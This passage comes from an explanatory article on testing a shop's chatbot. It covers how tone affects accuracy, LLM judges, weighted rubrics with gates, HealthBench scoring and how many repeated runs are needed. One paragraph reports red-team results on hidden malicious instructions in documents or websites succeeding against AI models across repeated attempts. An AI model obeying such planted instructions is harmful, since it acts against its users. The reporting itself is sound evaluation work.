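The first two models' scores barely changed, but the smaller two lost 10 to 11 points under the tone that hurt each most. GPT-5 nano gave about 63 fewer right answers with threats than with neutral wording. The evidence for Flash Lite is especially good because its answers were the same in every run, so the researchers had to compare individual questions.

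Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between different modes of reasoning, but they call this speculative. A simpler possibility is that any irrelevant text distracts a small model. The neutral prompts had no added sentence, while the flattering and threatening ones often had two, so the amount of text changed along with the tone. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about the weather, would help separate the effect of tone from that of length. All three experiments also told the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, unlike most conversations with customers.

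In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) studied how prompt tone affects qualities such as clarity, depth and conciseness, rather than accuracy. They scored 22,500 exchanges in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the best style varied by language, and assertive prompts worked best in Spanish. A clearer reply can still contain a false return period, so the shop can't use these scores to predict whether a rude customer will get wrong information.

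### A test that varies one thing at a time

The shop can check its judges by writing replies in which facts and tone vary independently. Each reply combines one opening with one ending:

| Part | Versions |
|---|---|
| Opening | "Thank you for asking." / "Here is our answer." / "Learn to read receipts." |
| Ending | "Our return period is 30 days, so we can't take them back." / "Our return period is 60 days, so we can take them back." |

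The three openings have the same number of words, so a preference for length can't pass for a preference about tone. The shop would write similar sets for other questions and give every reply to both judges. The accuracy judge also needs the policy, so that it doesn't have to guess which ending is true. Suppose that it passes these shares of the replies:

| Facts | Thanks | Neutral opening | Insult |
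|---|---|---|---|
| True | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| False | 21% | 8% | 5% |

A judge that ignored tone would give the same result across each row. This judge wrongly rejects 16% of the true replies that open with an insult and wrongly accepts 21% of the false replies that open with thanks. If the shop's chatbot is nearly always courteous, the 21% error rate matters most, and a test using only neutral replies would have put it at 8%. For the politeness judge, the results should be the same down each column. If it passes fewer of the refusals, it may be marking replies as impolite because they give bad news.

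Testing the chatbot requires varying both the prompt and the customer's message. The developer can run the same questions with the current prompt, with an added instruction to be warm, and with an added instruction to be brief and neutral. The neutral instruction serves the same purpose as the cold training. Each question should come in several versions: plain, rude, sad, with a false claim that the return period is 60 days, and with both sadness and the false claim. Code can check `returnable` and `limit_days` without being influenced by tone. The accuracy and politeness judges then grade `message` separately, because it may include a promise that the fields don't support.

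The comparison should combine any repeated runs of each question into one result, then count the questions whose result changed. Suppose that adding the warm instruction turns 14 of 200 answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by five percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The developer would therefore have good reason to suspect the instruction, even if every message had become more polite.

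## How do several checks and repeated runs become one verdict?

The same reply can pass some of the shop's checks for format, truth and tone and fail others. The shop has to combine these results into a verdict on each reply, then use the verdicts on many replies to decide whether to release the chatbot.

### Four ways to combine the checks

Suppose each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the shop adds the results with weights:

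Score = 0.4 × truth + 0.4 × tone + 0.2 × format

| Reply | Truth | Tone | Format | All must pass | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with a gate on truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite, right, JSON | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: rude, right, JSON | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fail | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C: polite, wrong, JSON | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fail | 0.6 | 0 |
| D: polite, right, plain text | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fail | 0.8 | 0.8 |

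B and C both score 0.6, so the shop can't use the weighted sum to tell a rude reply with the right answer from a polite one with the wrong answer. The sum also puts D in second place, although the returns program can't read it. Requiring every check to pass avoids both problems, but then a reply whose only fault is not expressing regret would fail along with one that falsely promises a refund.

A gate is a condition that a reply must meet before it can score any points. With a gate on truth, C drops to 0 and B stays at 0.6. A gate on format would drop D to 0.

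A priority order compares two replies on the most important property first and uses the next property only to break a tie. If the shop puts format first, then truth, then tone, the ranking is A, B, C, D. Weights produce the same ranking if each is larger than all the lower ones combined. With 4 for format, 2 for truth and 1 for tone, the replies score 7, 6, 5 and 3. But a ranking doesn't show which replies are good enough to send.

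The shop could also report the three results separately. This keeps all three visible, but someone still has to decide whether to replace the current chatbot with one that is more accurate and less polite.

Some benchmarks combine these methods. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which has 100 programming tasks, gives partial credit through weighted criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and failing one caps the score, for example at 0.60. A few tasks also have gates, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and violating one reduces the score to zero. The shop could use gates for format and truth, a blocker for insults, and ordinary points for thanks or regret.

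*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) also uses an LLM judge only to decide whether an answer meets each of six criteria. Code then adds up the weights and applies the gates, which the judge can't change.

### When the criteria don't determine a winner

Without weights, the shop would have no basis for ranking B against C. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A student asks how to get to campus. One response describes two options and their costs, while the other briefly recommends one option. Each meets two of the four criteria. With one set of weights the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with another it loses by the same margin.

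Without weights, we can safely rank one response above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. By this rule, A beats B, C and D, but B and C remain unranked. If the shop specifies only that truth counts for more than tone, B beats C whatever the exact weights are.

Pan and colleagues tested whether LLM judges follow this limit. They told the judges which response was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them not to name a winner if each response had an advantage. The instructions also ruled out weights and majority votes. Six open models with reasoning turned off handled all the simple cases correctly, but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 instances where a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, it chose the one that was better on more criteria, as in the banned majority vote.

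Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a missing rule. When GPT-6.1-sol judged actual responses and was given no rule for the trade-off, it named a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. The shop can avoid this by having its judge assess one property at a time, then applying its own rule to the results in code.

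The accuracy of a sound rule still depends on whose scores go into it. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues predicted each person's overall preference from ratings of individual criteria. The predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time when they used that person's own ratings and 28.8% of the time when they used the average of other people's ratings.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are simple, but they can let minor criteria together outweigh an essential one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a response that names the wrong city as the capital of France outscores one that says Paris because of its heading and friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem by rewarding the same quality several times.

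Their method asks a model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders. Each clear preference becomes a ratio, such as 2 to 1, in a table that compares every criterion with every other. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of numbers that best fits all the ratios together. Suppose the shop prefers truth to format, truth to tone, and format to tone:

| | Truth | Format | Tone | Weight |
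|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Format | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Tone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |

B now scores 0.80 and C scores 0.51, which breaks the tie. On six benchmarks, scoring with this method's weights identified the preferred response more often than scoring with equal weights did. But C still gets about half the points despite making a false promise, so better weights don't remove the need for a gate.

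### How often does a reply pass everything?

Suppose 90% of the chatbot's replies are accurate, 95% are polite and 99% have valid JSON. If the three kinds of failure are independent, the share that passes all three is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 84.6%

Failures on different checks may not be independent, so the joint pass rate, the share of replies that pass every check, depends on how much the failures overlap. For example, 1,000 replies might include 100 inaccurate ones, 50 rude ones and 10 with faulty JSON. If no reply has more than one fault, 160 replies fail and the joint pass rate is 84%. If every reply that is rude or has faulty JSON is also inaccurate, only 100 fail and the rate is 90%. The joint pass rate can't be higher than the lowest pass rate on any single check, or lower than 1 minus the sum of the failure rates.

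The range widens as the shop adds properties. With eight properties that each hold 99% of the time, the joint rate could be anywhere from 92% to 99%. The shop can measure the joint rate directly by running every check on the same replies, but not if it tests format on one set of replies and tone on another, or if it stops checking each reply at the first failure and keeps only the separate totals.

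### HealthBench as a weighted rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies weighted scoring on a large scale. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model has to answer the last message in each. *Dissecting HealthBench* counts 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, developed by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound. The score for one conversation is

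Score = points for all the criteria met, including penalties / total positive points

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, illustrates this with a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. The table applies the guide's criteria to two invented replies.

| Criterion | Points | Complete reply with an invented fact | Shorter reply with no inventions |
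|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she might need insulin | 5 | Met | Met |
| Gives instructions for safe monitoring | 7 | Met | Met |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Is too technical | −2 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **14/22 = 64%** | **12/22 = 55%** |

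The reply with the invented fact scores higher, although the invention might be dangerous. A rubric can also deduct points for omissions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a real HealthBench item in which a user wants to fix neck pain from looking at a phone. Instructions for relieving the strain earn 9 points, and advice to text less earns 6. A reply loses 5 points if it doesn't recommend professional help for worsening symptoms or numbness. A reply that left out that recommendation but met all the positive criteria and had no other faults would still score at least 67%.

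HealthBench lets a single conversation score below zero but limits a model's overall average to between 0 and 1. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well models summarise clinical evidence, uses a similar formula but sets each negative score to zero before averaging. Scores of 1 and −0.5 therefore average 0.25 under HealthBench's method and 0.5 under *EvidenceAgentBench*'s. *EvidenceAgentBench* also deducts 6 points for an invented citation, more than the 5 a model earns for getting both the direction and size of an effect right. On an item worth 10 points, an otherwise perfect answer with one invented citation still scores 40%.

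### Does the grader agree with physicians?

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to grade whether a HealthBench response meets each criterion, and checked its grades against 60,896 judgements by physicians. GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always gave that answer would score about 0.44. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the physicians' judgements further.

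OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas found that at least one physician dissented in 22.5% of the cases. Differences between lenient and strict physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case.

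Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test conversations might therefore help only a little, because these categories explained about 3% of the variation.

### What a weighted total hides

A total score can hide which criteria a model failed. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria on five clinical tasks but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The range for trivial criteria is very uncertain because there were only ten of them, but the models clearly missed most of the critical ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that omissions affecting safety should cap the score, so that points for minor criteria can't make up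 for them.

The score also depends on how the criteria are divided. Suppose a criterion worth 4 points requires a reply to thank the customer and state the return period. A reply that does only one of these scores 0, but it would score 2 if each requirement were a separate criterion worth 2 points. If the original criterion accepted either one, the same reply would score 4, and splitting the criterion would lower that to 2. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that splitting such criteria moved scores on the affected conversations in HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test, by up to 15.9 points but did not change the order of the models.

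*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not explaining transparently why some criteria are worth more than others. But requiring a response to pass every criterion would be a poor replacement for weighted scoring. A model with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would meet all ten only 11% of the time, and the test would barely register improvements short of perfection.

Partial credit makes those improvements visible. With partial credit, the four models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. Yang and colleagues explain that developers also need a single number to choose training examples or reward a model during reinforcement learning. A shop can use a total score to choose between two chatbots while still applying gates to each reply.

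### What has succeeded HealthBench?

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) therefore includes scores adjusted for length:

Adjusted score = score − r × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The value of r is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers conversations with clinicians. OpenAI estimated these values by running several models at different levels of verbosity. The next table uses results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

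| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 57.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

On the original HealthBench, the adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to last. OpenAI believes the original is approaching its noise ceiling, where inconsistent grading hides further progress. It recommends HealthBench Professional for testing the best models.

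Other successors adapt the idea to particular countries. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) rewrote 79 consultations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers and available medicines. Two physicians who independently graded the same responses agreed on 75.6% of the criteria (κ = 0.51). The 18 models ranked almost the same on the adapted version as on a plain translation, but 17.7% of the verdicts on the modified criteria changed. Regrading alone reversed 7.3%, so some of those changes came from the judge.

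### Atomic and aggregated oracles

Each check so far has produced a verdict on one output. Dobslaw and colleagues call such a check an atomic oracle. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle to several observations and combines the results. The observations might be repeated runs with the same input, runs with different wordings or settings, or several judges' verdicts on the same output.

There are three kinds of rule for combining them:

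- **Strict:** every observation has to pass.
- **Threshold:** a set share has to pass, such as nine out of ten.
- **Distributional:** the test reports how results vary, for example with a confidence interval or the worst result.

Dobslaw and colleagues suggest a strict rule for a required JSON format and a majority rule for politeness. The majority rule suits the shop's soft requirement for thanks or regret, though a majority is a low standard. A chatbot that insulted 40% of its customers would also pass under this rule, so it doesn't suit the hard requirement against insults.

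They also ran an Android testing agent ten times with each of two models. The agent had to create a flashcard set called "Computer Science" within 20 actions, and it succeeded nine times with GPT-4o and once with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o fails a strict rule that every run must succeed, but passes a threshold of 80%. A distributional report would also include the 95% confidence interval for its success rate, which is about 55% to almost 100%. The interval for GPT-3.5 ends at about 45%, so ten runs are enough to show that GPT-4o is better on this task, but not to measure either rate precisely.

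The exact wording of the atomic check can also change the score. GPT-3.5's one success took 20 actions, but the sample test code requires fewer than 20, so its score under that code would be zero.

### Do testing tools support repeated runs?

Dobslaw and colleagues examined six open-source testing tools: Opik, DeepEval, RAGAs, Promptfoo, Phoenix and Giskard. All six supported both fixed rules and LLM judges, and Promptfoo partly supported weighting different checks. None had explicit rules for combining repeated runs of the same input into a verdict. Phoenix averaged them, and the others treated each run as a separate result.

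The survey appeared in April 2026, and these tools may have changed since. The gap already had an exception in December 2025, when Inspect Evals updated its version of HealthBench to handle repeated runs. In the part that tests judges, a criterion counts as met if more than half of the repeated verdicts mark it as met. A tester whose tool lacks such a rule can write one in a few lines of code, but choosing the right rule and number of runs is harder.

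### How many runs are enough?

Suppose ten replies to the headphones question all have valid JSON. If the true failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the probability of ten passes is (1 − f)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when f is about 26%, so ten clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. For n clean runs, the limit is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

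| Runs | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Chance that a system with 1% failures passes every run | Chance that a system with 10% failures passes every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | Practically zero |

A strict rule therefore means little unless the number of runs is stated. A system that produces valid JSON 99% of the time passes a ten-run test 90% of the time but fails a 299-run test 95% of the time. The shop should first decide what failure rate it can accept. To allow one failure and still keep the limit on the failure rate at 1%, it needs 473 runs.

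Repeating a failed test until it passes defeats the purpose of testing. A chatbot that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten runs of a test, but a 72% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. A tester who wants to stop early or continue after a doubtful result needs a sequential rule, which sets the stopping conditions in advance to control the risk of error.

When OpenAI tests whether a model resists people seeking harmful help, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n of the attacker's attempts. In a related test by the security company Gray Swan, malicious instructions hidden in documents or websites succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on the number of attempts, since a single attempt would succeed less often.

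### More runs or more questions?

The arithmetic assumes independent observations, but repeated runs of one question often aren't independent evidence about the chatbot as a whole. It might answer the headphones question correctly 300 times and fail every time a customer asks about a gift card. If r is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same question, and the tester runs each question m times, N runs are worth about

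N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 30 questions, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55. Asking 300 different questions once each would give a better estimate of the overall failure rate, while repeated runs are better for finding out whether a particular question gets a consistent answer.

Repeated runs are still needed at temperature 0, because server load can change the output. If a developer removes this variation, ten runs of one question all give the same output and count as only one observation. The shop should test with the settings its customers will get.

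The choice of questions also adds uncertainty to an average score. Inspect Evals estimates this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the conversation scores, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average changes. On 250 HealthBench conversations, GPT-5.1 scored 50.2% and o3 scored 50.5%, each with a standard error of about two points, so the difference is far too small to rank them.

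### Is it the model or the judge that varies?

When a reply passes in one run and fails in the next, the model may have written something different, or the judge may have graded the same text differently. The shop can separate the two by saving each reply and having the judge grade it several times. Suppose the chatbot answers a question ten times and the judge grades each answer five times for politeness:

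| Number of replies | "Polite" verdicts for each |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 0 of 5 |

Overall, 72% of the verdicts are "polite", and their variance is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.202. The variance within each reply's verdicts averages 0.048 and comes from the judge. The other 0.154 comes mostly from differences between the replies. The judge therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

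If V_model and V_judge are these two parts, n is the number of replies and k is the number of verdicts on each, the variance of the average pass rate is

V_model / n + V_judge / (n × k)

With 50 verdicts, grading 50 different replies once each gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 13 for grading ten replies five times each. Repeated grading is more useful when the shop has to decide about a particular reply, because a majority vote can correct the judge's occasional slips, though not a mistake it makes every time.

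Changing the judge can shift a score more than rerunning the same judge. Inspect Evals tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 250 conversations from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The model scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in OpenAI's original results, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The standard error of 1.7 points is too small to explain the gap. A more lenient judge is a likely cause, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

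Requiring every reply to pass magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of good replies, a perfect chatbot has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 replies without a rejection. OpenAI makes a similar point about its tests with many attempts, where both the model and the grader have to be right every time.

### A release rule for the shop

The shop could ask 300 different questions once each and use these rules:

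| Requirement | Check | Verdict on one reply | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON with the right values | Code | Must pass | No failures |
| True and consistent `message` | Judge with the policy | Must pass | No failures that a person confirms |
| No insult, mockery or blame | Judge with the customer's question | Must pass | No failures that a person confirms |
| Thanks or regret in a refusal | Judge | Separate score | At least 90% of refusals |

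If all 300 replies pass the first three rows, the rate of replies with at least one detectable hard failure is probably below 1%. People review only the replies that the judge rejects, so they miss any rude replies it accepts. If the judge catches 60% of rude replies, as in the earlier example, the upper limit for rudeness is about 1% divided by 0.6, or 1.7%.

The rule would also sometimes reject a chatbot the shop would have been happy to use. A chatbot with one hard failure in every 1,000 replies, for example, would pass 74% of the time. If the shop can't accept that, it can test more questions and allow a few failures, as long as it decides how many to allow before seeing the results.
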